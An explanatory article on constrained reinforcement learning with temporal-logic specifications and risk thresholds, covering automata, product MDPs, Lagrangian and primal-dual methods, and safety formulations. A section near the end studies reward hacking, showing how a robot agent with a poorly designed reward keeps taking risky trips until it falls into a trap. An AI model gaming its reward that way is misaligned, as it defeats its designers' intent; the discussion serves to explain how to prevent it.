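# Constrained reinforcement learning with temporal specifications and risk thresholds, solved by linear programming

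## Background: decision processes, temporal specifications and long-run reward

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error how to act in an environment whose workings they do not know beforehand. In its usual form the agent collects a numerical reward at every step and tries to make the total large. Constrained reinforcement learning with temporal specifications replaces the reward with conditions on the agent's whole future behaviour: that a robot reaches a target, say, or never enters a forbidden area, or keeps returning to its charging station. One condition is the objective, and the agent tries to satisfy it with the highest possible probability. The others are constraints, each of which has to hold with at least a set probability. With one objective $\varphi$, one constraint $\psi$ and a risk threshold $q$, the agent looks for a policy $\pi$ (a rule for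 choosing actions) that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\varphi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\psi)\ \ge\ q .$$

A threshold of $q = 0.9$ allows the constraint to fail in at most one run in ten.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) addresses this problem directly. Its two versions differ substantially. The November 2025 version allows any specification that a finite automaton can check. The August 2026 revision covers only recurrence, which requires the agent to visit some set of states infinitely often, and adds bounds on the number of samples needed for learning.

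### Decision processes and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a finite set of actions. For every state $s$ and action $a$, it specifies the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that the next state is $s'$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. A run of the process is an infinite sequence $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \ldots$ of states and actions.

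As an example, a robot has three states: a charging station $c$, a target $t$ and a trap $u$. It starts at $c$, where it can *wait* or *go*. Waiting leaves it at $c$. Going takes it to $t$ with probability 0.9 and to $u$ with probability 0.1. From $t$ its only action is to return to $c$, and it can never leave $u$.

In general, a policy maps the history of states and actions so far to a probability distribution over the next action. A deterministic policy always puts all the probability on one action, while a randomised policy can spread it over several. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. For example, "always wait" is stationary and deterministic, and "at $c$, go with probability 0.2" is stationary and randomised.

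Some policies need memory, but rarely of the whole history. A finite-memory policy keeps one of finitely many modes, updates it after each step, and chooses its action based on the mode and the current state. "Go once, then wait for ever" needs two modes. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a tutorial by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues on checking MDPs by computer, gives an example that also randomises. The system can attempt a task by a safe procedure, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise restarts, or by a risky one, which succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails and needs a reset. The policy takes the risky procedure with probability 0.4 at the first attempt and the safe one at every later attempt. Two modes are enough for this policy, which enters the failure state with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

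A mixture policy draws one of several policies with fixed probabilities before the run starts, then follows that policy throughout. This can lead to different long-run behaviour from randomising at every step. A robot that goes with probability 0.2 at each decision is still waiting after $n$ decisions with probability $0.8^n$, so it eventually goes with probability one. If it instead draws "always go" with probability 0.2 and "always wait" with probability 0.8 before the run, it waits for ever with probability 0.8.

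Verification papers often write "strategy", "scheduler" or "adversary" for policy and "memoryless" for stationary. The term "mixed strategy" can be confusing. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses it for any strategy that is not deterministic, not in the sense of drawing a policy at the start.

### Specifications on infinite runs

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 as a language for verifying computer programs. A formula combines basic statements about the current state, such as "the robot is at $t$", with the connectives of ordinary logic and with operators about time: $\mathsf{G}$ (always), $\mathsf{F}$ (eventually), $\mathsf{X}$ (at the next step) and $\mathsf{U}$ (until). Three short formulas cover a good part of what engineers ask for:

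- $\mathsf{G}\,\neg u$: always avoid $u$.
- $\mathsf{F}\,t$: eventually reach $t$.
- $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,c$: visit $c$ infinitely often. Read literally, at every moment there is still a visit to $c$ now or later.

The order of the operators matters. $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,c$ means that from some moment on the robot never leaves $c$, which is much stronger than $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,c$. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) show in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that standard control problems translate readily into such formulas. Balancing a pole on a cart is $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{up}$, driving an underpowered car up a hill is $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{goal}$, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\textit{up}$.

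Each formula is either true or false of a given infinite run. A run that first enters $u$ at the millionth step violates $\mathsf{G}\,\neg u$ as fully as one that enters $u$ at once. After finitely many steps, however, an observer may not be able to tell whether a formula is true. A visit to $u$ proves $\mathsf{G}\,\neg u$ false, but no finite observation proves it true. Conversely, a visit to $t$ proves $\mathsf{F}\,t$ true, but no finite observation proves it false. For $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,c$, no finite observation proves either, unless the observer knows something about the environment, for instance that there is no way out of $u$.

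Because the environment is random, a policy produces a distribution over runs, and the formula is true of some share of them. That share is the policy's satisfaction probability. *PlatoLTL* (2026), which trains a single agent on many LTL tasks, writes it as an expectation:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\varphi)\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\rho\models\varphi\}\big],$$

where $\rho$ is a run and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the run satisfies $\varphi$ and 0 otherwise. For the robot the values are easy to work out by hand.

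| Policy | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg u$ | $\mathsf{F}\,t$ | $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,c$ | $\mathsf{F}\,t \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always go | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| At each visit to $c$, go with probability 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture: 0.2 always go, 0.8 always wait | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Go once, then wait for ever | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

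The second row contains zeros because a robot that always goes survives $n$ trips with probability $0.9^n$, which tends to zero. Surviving forever is possible in principle, but it has probability zero.

In the last column, only the policy with memory succeeds. Every stationary policy scores zero, because the robot either has no chance of going and never reaches the target, or has a positive probability of going and keeps making trips until it falls into the trap. A mixture of stationary policies also scores zero because each policy in it does.

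### Recurrence, and automata for everything else

The simplest specification on infinite runs is the recurrence objective. It names a set $C$ of states and asks that the run visit $C$ infinitely often. Writing $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho)$ for the set of states that occur infinitely often in $\rho$, its probability under a policy is

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\big(\mathrm{Inf}(\rho)\cap C\neq\emptyset\big).$$

Checking recurrence takes no memory, because the current state shows whether the robot is in $C$. Reaching and avoiding are special cases of recurrence when the states are absorbing, meaning that the process never leaves them. In the revision, Wagner and colleagues use the fact that reaching an absorbing state means visiting it infinitely often, and avoiding an absorbing trap means visiting its complement infinitely often. In the robot's world $u$ is absorbing, so $\mathsf{G}\,\neg u$ is recurrence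 of $\{c, t\}$. But $t$ is not absorbing, and "go once, then wait" visits it only once, so it can satisfy $\mathsf{F}\,t$ while failing the recurrence objective for $t$. Checking $\mathsf{F}\,t$ therefore requires a record of whether the robot has visited $t$.

A deterministic Rabin automaton records a run's progress using finitely many states. It begins in a fixed starting state and reads one label per step, which is the set of basic statements that hold at that step. Its current state and the label uniquely determine its next state. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs $(A_1, R_1), \ldots, (A_k, R_k)$ of sets of automaton states. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair $(A, R)$, it visits some state in $A$ infinitely often and every state in $R$ only finitely often. Forejt and colleagues and Hahn and colleagues write the two sets in the opposite order, which matters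 when comparing formulas across papers.

An automaton with two states, *here* and *away*, shows what $R$ does. It moves to *here* whenever the robot is at $c$ and to *away* otherwise. With the pair $(\{\textit{here}\}, \emptyset)$, it accepts exactly the runs that satisfy $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,c$. With the pair $(\{\textit{here}\}, \{\textit{away}\})$, it accepts exactly those that satisfy $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,c$, because the robot may be elsewhere only finitely often. No deterministic automaton can recognise $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,c$ with an "infinitely often" condition alone.

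The specifications that some deterministic Rabin automaton can check are called ω-regular. They include everything expressible in LTL and some properties that are not, such as "$c$ holds at every even-numbered step, whatever happens in between". In the worst case, the number of automaton states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, although Forejt and colleagues note that in practice the automaton is much smaller than the MDP. Often it is essentially a counter. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Three states are enough, for no visit, one visit and more than one, and the automaton accepts the runs that reach the one-visit state and never leave it.

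Much work on learning instead uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which have only an "infinitely often" condition and make up for the missing set $R$ with a restricted amount of guessing. An unrestricted nondeterministic automaton can give wrong probabilities when the future is random, because the right guess may depend on events that have not happened yet. In a limit-deterministic automaton, the guess becomes an extra action for the agent that changes the automaton's state but not the environment's. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses this construction.

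### The product of environment and automaton

Three automaton states suffice for "reach $t$ and never enter $u$". The automaton starts in *open*, moves to *done* when the robot reaches $t$, and moves from either state to *lost* if the robot enters $u$. It never leaves *lost*. The acceptance pair is $(\{\textit{done}\}, \emptyset)$.

The product MDP runs the environment and the automaton side by side. Its states are pairs $(s, m)$ of an environment state and an automaton state, and its actions are those of the environment. Its transition probabilities are

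$$P^{\otimes}\big((s',m')\mid(s,m),a\big)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if the automaton moves from } m \text{ to } m' \text{ on reading } s',\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Three environment states and three automaton states make nine pairs, but the robot can reach only four of them from the start.

| Product state | Action | Next product state |
|---|---|---|
| ($c$, open) | wait | ($c$, open) |
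| ($c$, open) | go | ($t$, done) with probability 0.9; ($u$, lost) with probability 0.1 |
| ($t$, done) | return | ($c$, done) |
| ($c$, done) | wait | ($c$, done) |
| ($c$, done) | go | ($t$, done) with probability 0.9; ($u$, lost) with probability 0.1 |
| ($u$, lost) | stay | ($u$, lost) |

At the charging station, the robot has to take the risk before it has seen the target and refuse it afterwards. A stationary policy on the original MDP cannot do both, because the two situations are the same state $c$. In the product they are separate states, ($c$, open) and ($c$, done), and the second coordinate records what still matters about the past. The policy "go at ($c$, open), wait at ($c$, done)" is stationary and deterministic on the product. It satisfies the specification with probability 0.9, which is the highest possible because every way of reaching $t$ involves at least one trip.

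Because the automaton is deterministic, every run of the MDP corresponds to exactly one run of the product. Le and colleagues state that any policy therefore satisfies the specification with the same probability in both. To carry out a product policy in the real environment, the agent keeps the automaton's current state as its memory and updates it according to the automaton's transitions. A stationary policy on the product thus becomes a finite-memory policy on the original MDP.

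The product also simplifies the specification. "Reach $t$ and never enter $u$" becomes a recurrence condition, which requires visiting the set {($t$, done), ($c$, done)} infinitely often. With general Rabin pairs, the agent must reach suitable end components, which are regions where it can stay forever and move from any state to any other. For a single specification without constraints, some deterministic stationary policy on the product is always optimal. For several specifications, Forejt and colleagues add one automaton after another, so that a product state holds the environment state and the current state of every automaton. The sizes multiply, so a thousand environment states and two automata of ten states each give up to 100,000 product states.

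### Discounted and limit-average reward

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise rewards and know nothing of automata, so it matters how rewards over an infinite run add up. Let $r_i$ be the reward at step $i$. The discounted objective uses a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and weights the reward at step $i$ by $\gamma^i$. The limit-average objective is the reward per step in the long run:

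$$J_{\gamma}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}r_i\Big],\qquad J_{\mathrm{avg}}(\pi)=\liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}r_i\Big].$$

The definition uses the lower limit because under some history-dependent policies the average reward keeps oscillating without converging. Under a stationary policy on a finite MDP, the limit always exists.

Discounted reward and limit-average reward can rank two runs in opposite order. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a run with reward 1 in each of its first ten steps and 0 afterwards has a discounted reward of $(1 - 0.9^{10})/0.1 \approx 6.5$ and a limit average of 0. A run with reward 0 in each of its first ten steps and 1 at every later step has a discounted reward of $0.9^{10}/0.1 \approx 3.5$ and a limit average of 1.

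Raising the discount factor to 0.99 ranks this pair correctly, with values of about 9.6 and 90.4. But for any fixed $\gamma$, a delay of $n$ steps with $\gamma^n < 1/2$ reverses the ranking again, and the length of the relevant delays in a given MDP depends on transition probabilities that a learning agent does not know. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) also note in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that most algorithms for discounted reward become less stable as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

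Limit-average reward is the more natural objective for specifications on infinite runs because, like recurrence, it does not depend on any finite stretch of the run. The match is imperfect because recurrence does not depend on how frequently the automaton accepts. Hahn and colleagues compare two policies. The first makes the automaton accept once every ten steps with certainty. Under the second, the automaton accepts at every step with probability one half and otherwise never accepts. The first policy satisfies the specification with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5, but if each acceptance earns one unit of reward, the first averages 0.1 per step and the second 0.5. A faithful translation must assign rewards more carefully, and in general it needs a reward machine, an automaton whose rewards may depend on the past.

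Convergence proofs for average-reward learning usually assume that the agent can get from every state to every other under some policy. Kazemi and colleagues point out that the product can lack this property even when the environment has it. For example, once the automaton above has moved from *open* to *done*, it never moves back, wherever the robot goes.

### Learning a model and planning on it

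So far we have assumed that the transition probabilities are known, so a good policy can be computed from them. When they are unknown, the agent has two broad options: it can estimate them, or it can learn a policy without estimating them. Shao (2025) surveys both at length in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*. Methods that skip the estimation are called model-free. The classic example is Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action in each state and corrects its estimates after every step.

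Model-based reinforcement learning estimates the transition probabilities and then plans as though the estimate were the truth. In the simplest scheme the agent tries each action $a$ in each state $s$ a fixed number $N$ of times, counts how often each successor occurs, and sets

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{\text{number of samples in which } s' \text{ followed } (s,a)}{N}.$$

For a temporal specification, it then builds the product of the estimated MDP and the automaton and computes an optimal policy for that product. The automaton requires no extra samples, because its transitions are known exactly and the agent has to estimate only those of the environment.

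Theoretical work often gives the agent a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample of the next state for any state-action pair. Without one, the agent must reach a state before it can try an action there, though it may be allowed to restart from the initial state. Yang and colleagues treat this as a restricted form of sampling from a generative model, so impossibility results for the generative model also hold without one.

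Planning with an estimated model is riskier for infinite runs than for short ones. Suppose that waiting at the charging station actually sends the robot into the trap with probability 0.001 per step. An agent that samples this action 100 times sees no accident with probability $0.999^{100}$, or about 0.90. If it sees none, it concludes that waiting is harmless and estimates that "go once, then wait for ever" reaches $t$ and never enters $u$ with probability about 0.9. The true probability is zero, because a robot that waits for ever eventually enters the trap with probability one.

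## Why safety is stated as a constraint and not folded into the objective

Stating safety as a constraint lets a designer set a limit, called the risk threshold, on how often a robot may behave unsafely. The designer can't set this limit by folding safety into the objective. One such objective is the probability of satisfying the single specification "finish the job and stay safe". Another is the probability of finishing the job plus a weighted probability of staying safe.

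### The constrained problem

The problem extends directly to several constraints $\psi_1, \ldots, \psi_n$, each with its own threshold:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\varphi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\psi_i)\ \ge\ q_i,\qquad i=1,\ldots,n .$$

The maximum is over all policies, including mixture policies and policies with memory. A policy is feasible if it meets every threshold. With one constraint, it is easy to check whether a feasible policy exists by comparing the highest achievable probability of $\psi$ with $q$. With several constraints, each threshold may be achievable alone even though no policy meets them all. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an algorithm that decides whether some policy meets all the thresholds and, if so, constructs one. Its running time is polynomial in the size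 of the MDP.

Some requirements set an upper limit instead, for example that a robot keeps returning to a blocked corridor with probability at most 0.05. They need no separate treatment. Every run satisfies either $\psi$ or its complement $\neg\psi$, so

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\psi)\le r\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\neg\psi)\ge 1-r .$$

The complement of an ω-regular specification is also ω-regular, so Wagner and colleagues can write every upper limit in the November 2025 version as a lower limit on the complement. This doesn't always work in the August 2026 revision, because the complement of "visit $C$ infinitely often" is "from some moment on, stay outside $C$", which in general is not a recurrence objective. The revision can still express upper limits when the states in question are absorbing.

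The objective and the constraint are evaluated separately. If the agent can leave an unsafe state $u$, a run may pass through $u$ and then reach the target. That run counts as a success for the objective and a failure for the constraint. A designer who wants to count only safe successes can make $\varphi\wedge\psi$ the objective and keep $\psi$ as a constraint.

### A case where the combined goal goes wrong

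In the November 2025 version, Wagner and colleagues use a small reach-avoid problem to show why a constraint is needed. The agent should reach $t$ and avoid $u$, and it chooses between two actions. Action $a$ is always safe and reaches $t$ with probability 0.5. Action $b$ reaches $t$ with probability 0.6 and ends in $u$ with probability 0.4.

Maximising the probability of "reach $t$ and avoid $u$" selects $b$, since 0.6 is more than 0.5. The agent then ends in the unsafe state in four runs out of ten. Under the combined specification, a run that ends in $u$ is no worse than a run that misses the target safely, so the agent accepts any loss of safety for a slightly better chance of success. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, make the general point that maximising the probability of $\varphi\wedge\psi$ does not guarantee that the probability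 of $\psi$ reaches its threshold.

Now make reaching $t$ the objective and avoiding $u$ a constraint with $q = 0.9$. If the agent plays $b$ with probability $x$, then

$$\Pr(\text{reach } t)=0.5(1-x)+0.6x=0.5+0.1x,\qquad \Pr(\text{avoid } u)=1-0.4x .$$

The constraint requires $1-0.4x\ge 0.9$, so $x$ can be at most 1/4. Success increases with $x$, so the optimal policy plays $b$ with probability 1/4. It reaches $t$ with probability 0.525 and avoids $u$ with probability 0.9.

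Here, accepting ten percentage points more danger raises the chance of success by 2.5 points, and many designers would decline. Xuan and Wang give a more persuasive case for accepting risk, in which a fleet of surveillance drones has to return to base for inspection and charging. Requiring every drone to return with certainty may severely limit the surveillance, and the operator may prefer to lose one occasionally.

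### Weighted sums and the price of risk

A weighted sum distinguishes an unsafe run from a harmless failure, but no weight singles out the policy the designer wants. Suppose the agent maximises $\Pr(\text{reach } t)+\lambda\Pr(\text{avoid } u)$ with weight $\lambda\ge 0$. Action $a$ scores $0.5+\lambda$ and action $b$ scores $0.6+0.6\lambda$, so the agent always plays $b$ when $\lambda<0.25$ and always plays $a$ when $\lambda>0.25$. At $\lambda=0.25$, both actions and every mix of them score 0.75. The policy the designer wants, which plays $b$ with probability 1/4, is then optimal, but so is always playing $b$, which breaks the constraint.

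The same problem arises beyond this example. A weighted sum always has a maximiser that does not randomise (on the product MDP), while a threshold often requires randomisation. Etessami and colleagues illustrate this with three actions and two targets. The first action reaches only the first target, with probability 0.6. The second reaches only the second target, with probability 0.8. The third reaches both with probability 0.5. Plotting the two probabilities for each action gives three corner points, and randomising fills in the lines between them. A weighted sum can always be maximised at a corner. But a designer who wants to maximise the first probability while requiring 0.65 for the second needs the point halfway between the last two corners, where the first probability is 0.25. Trying all corners is impractical in general, because Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs in which the number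 of corners grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with long-run averages. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a middle state between them. The optimal policy chooses between the available moves with a fair coin, so the agent spends a third of its time in each region and a third in the middle. A weighted objective would replace the requirements with a weight for time in each region, alongside a weight of 1 for time in the middle. If both region weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the middle, which leaves too little to meet both requirements. If either is above 1, the agent stays in one region permanently. If both equal 1, every policy scores the same.

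The weight is still informative. Subtracting the threshold gives the Lagrangian,

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\varphi)+\lambda\big(\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\psi)-q\big),$$

and $\lambda$ is then called a Lagrange multiplier. It acts as a price: the agent pays $\lambda$ for each unit by which it falls short of the threshold and earns $\lambda$ for each unit by which it exceeds it. With $q=0.9$, action $a$ is worth $0.5+0.1\lambda$ and action $b$ is worth $0.6-0.3\lambda$. The better of the two values is lowest at $\lambda=0.25$, where both equal 0.525. That is exactly the optimal success probability of the constrained problem.

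The constraint's Lagrange multiplier also measures how much the probability of success rises when the constraint is loosened. Lowering $q$ from 0.9 to 0.89 lets the agent play $b$ with probability 0.275, which raises the probability of success by 0.0025, to 0.5275. This is a gain of 0.25 per unit of extra risk.

The best Lagrange multiplier gives the optimal constrained value but does not by itself determine an optimal constrained policy. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that it does. The optimal constrained policy maximises the Lagrangian at that multiplier, but so do other policies, some of which violate the constraint.

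The right multiplier also depends on the environment. In the example, it is the extra success from $b$ divided by the extra risk, $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$. If $b$ reached $t$ with probability 0.7 and $u$ with probability 0.3, the multiplier would be $0.2/0.3$, or about 0.67, while the threshold $q=0.9$ would mean the same as before. As Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note, a designer who does not know the transition probabilities cannot set the multiplier in advance.

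### How primal-dual methods search for the price

Primal-dual methods adjust the multiplier during learning. In round $k$ the agent finds a policy $\pi_k$ that is best at the current price $\lambda_k$, then changes the price according to how well that policy met the constraint:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big\{0,\ \lambda_k-\eta\,\big(\Pr\nolimits_{\pi_k}(\psi)-q\big)\big\},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Too little safety makes risk more expensive, and more safety than necessary makes it cheaper. Each round is an ordinary learning problem with a single reward, which explains much of the method's popularity.

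In the reach-avoid example with $\eta=0.1$, $\lambda$ starts at 0 and the agent plays $b$, which falls 0.3 short of the threshold, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.03 a round. After nine rounds $\lambda$ reaches 0.27 and the agent switches to $a$. This exceeds the threshold by 0.1, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.01 a round until the agent switches back to $b$. From then on the agent plays $a$ three times for every time it plays $b$. The average over rounds is the correct mix, but the policy in any one round is either $a$, which is needlessly cautious, or $b$, which is unsafe in 40% of runs. Keeping only the latest policy therefore gives the wrong answer, however long the algorithm has run.

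Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general and propose to keep updating the multiplier after training. Their policy takes the current multiplier as an extra input, so its behaviour changes as the multiplier does. If some policy meets all constraints with room to spare, and under mild technical conditions, the resulting run satisfies its long-run average constraints with probability one, and its average reward is near-optimal, with a gap proportional to the step size. The method works for constraints on the share of time spent in a region because the agent can make up later for earlier shortfalls. It doesn't work for "never enter $u$", since no later caution repairs a run that has already entered $u$. For that constraint, the agent has to balance across runs, for example by choosing one of the policies at random before the run starts.

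Another remedy is to make the updates converge. Szepesvári recommends changing the policy slowly and the multiplier quickly, and reports that almost all papers with two learning speeds do the opposite. In a simulation with one state and two actions, where the optimal policy chooses each action half the time, the recommended order converged, though slowly and with oscillations. The reverse order kept swinging between the two actions. Szepesvári had not seen a complete analysis of the recommended scheme. More recently, according to *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025), Müller and colleagues (2024) took a related approach, adding a regularisation term to the Lagrangian, and proved that the last policy converges, not only the average. Convergence of the last policy rules out error cancellation, in which unsafe and overcautious rounds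 offset each other in the average.

An agent that knows or has estimated the transition probabilities can skip the search, because a linear program over visit frequencies computes the mix directly.

### Certainty, strict priority and expected cost

A probability threshold is one of several ways to separate safety from the objective, and these methods can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes past a restricted area. The designer wants the robot to deliver on time and stay out of the area.

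| Route | On time | Enters the area | Minutes inside, if it enters | Minutes inside, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Tunnel | 0.55 | 0.05 | 100 | 5 |
| Road | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.4 |

Four plausible ways of writing the safety requirement give four different answers.

| Requirement | Best choice | On time | Stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out with probability at least 0.9 | Tunnel with probability 6/7, road with 1/7 | 0.557 | 0.90 |
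| Stay out with probability 1 | None exists | – | – |
| Stay out as often as possible, then be on time | Bridge | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| At most one minute inside on average | Road | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Requiring probability 1 is an almost-sure constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines a version for costs, in which the total cost must stay below a limit with probability 1. An almost-sure constraint is the natural choice when complete safety is achievable. In the reach-avoid example it selects $a$. But a single unavoidable hazard, however rare, leaves no feasible policy, as it does here.

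Strict priority avoids that problem because it never requires more than the environment allows. *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2023) calls it lexicographic preference and treats it and weighting as the two main approaches to conflicting specifications. The agent maximises the probability of satisfying the most important specification, and considers the next one only to choose among the policies that achieve this maximum. The drawback is that the smallest gain in safety outweighs any loss of performance. The agent would still choose a bridge with 0.99 safety if it then delivered on time only once in a thousand runs.

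*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) softens the rule with a slack. The agent keeps all policies whose value for the first objective is within $\epsilon$ of the best, then optimises the next objective among them. With safety first, this amounts to a risk threshold equal to the highest achievable safety minus $\epsilon$. For the delivery robot, a slack of 0.09 gives a threshold of 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.9, and therefore the same mix of tunnel and road as the first row. Here, however, the designer sets the threshold relative to what the environment permits.

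Most safe reinforcement learning uses the last kind of requirement, a limit on expected cost. Several recent papers warn that such a limit guarantees little about a single run. *SteinGate* (2026) notes that many safe runs can offset a rare catastrophe in the average. According to *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy within its expected budget can still take isolated unsafe actions, so the paper's method checks each action against the remaining budget before the agent takes it. High-probability guarantees from learning theory do not change this. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the constraint holds with high probability over the randomness of learning, but it still limits an average, so 95% confidence that the constraint holds does not mean that a run has a 95% chance of staying within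 the limit.

A probability threshold below 1 also permits some bad runs, no matter how bad they are. The optimal mix for the delivery robot spends more than four minutes in the restricted area on average, because an hour and a half inside counts the same as a minute. If severity matters, the designer needs a cost limit or another specification about long stays.

The two kinds of constraint are related. If a run pays a cost of 1 on first entering the area and nothing afterwards, its expected cost is the probability of entering. With a cost for every unsafe step, the relation holds in one direction only. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers runs over the time steps $0$ to $T$ and charges $1-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$ for each unsafe step and $-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$ for each safe one. The total is the number of unsafe steps, $N$, minus $\delta$. Keeping its expectation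 at or below zero therefore gives

$$\Pr(N\ge 1)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[N]\ \le\ \delta .$$

The cost constraint implies the probabilistic one, but not the reverse. For example, the tunnel route enters the area with probability 0.05 but averages five minutes inside.

A looser cost constraint can instead accept unsafe policies. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain et al., 2019) replaces the probability that a whole run is safe with the average probability of being safe at each step. That average must be high if most runs are safe, but it can also be high when none are. If every run of 100 steps contains exactly one unsafe step, the average is 0.99. The paper shows that a suitably stricter limit restores the guarantee up to a chosen time horizon. Specifications on infinite runs have no such horizon, and recurrence specifications have no unsafe step to count.

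### Do scalar rewards invite reward hacking?

In the November 2025 version, Wagner and colleagues also argue for specifications because scalar rewards invite reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designer did not want.

The robot with the charging station, whose trips end in the trap one time in ten, shows how this can happen. The designer wants one successful trip and no accident. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every visit to the target and loses 5 for falling into the trap. Each trip is worth $0.9-0.5=0.4$ on average, so the robot keeps making trips until it falls in. If the penalty exceeds 9, trips lose reward on average and the robot never leaves the station. No penalty makes going once and then waiting forever the only optimal behaviour.

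The specification "reach $t$ and never enter $u$" produces the intended behavior, but so does a reward of 1 for only the first visit to $t$, with the same penalty of 5. The original reward failed because it did not depend on whether $t$ had already been visited. An automaton that records the first visit fixes this and keeps the reward scalar.

Specifications, like rewards, can have loopholes. A robot satisfies "eventually reach $t$" if it touches the target and then drives into the trap, and it satisfies "never enter $u$" by doing nothing. Most learning algorithms also convert the specification into rewards internally, and a careless conversion, such as giving a reward of one for each acceptance, reintroduces reward hacking. Reward hacking is therefore a good reason to use objectives with memory, but a weaker reason to reject scalar reward as such. The threshold limits the share of unsafe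 runs to at most $1-q$, regardless of how much extra success a higher share would allow.

### The reward hypothesis

Some researchers hold that constraints are at most a convenience, because a suitable scalar reward can express any goal worth stating. This idea is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton defended the related claim that "reward is enough" in 2021. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to them, reports that they think one reward can represent weighted objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and that they regard multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases.

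The hypothesis is trivially true when the goal is to follow a particular deterministic stationary policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) observe in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a reward of +1 for each action that agrees with the policy and −1 for any other is enough. However, the designer must already know the policy to write this reward, and the method fails for a randomized policy, such as one that plays $b$ a quarter of the time.

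Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what the hypothesis assumes. They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories, and prove that a reward can represent it if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

- Completeness: for any two distributions, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: whoever prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ also prefers $A$ to $C$.
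- Independence: mixing $A$ and $B$ with the same $C$, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if $B$ lies between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same transition in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that transition.

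The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms of expected utility. The fifth lets the reward depend only on the latest transition, with a discount that may vary between transitions.

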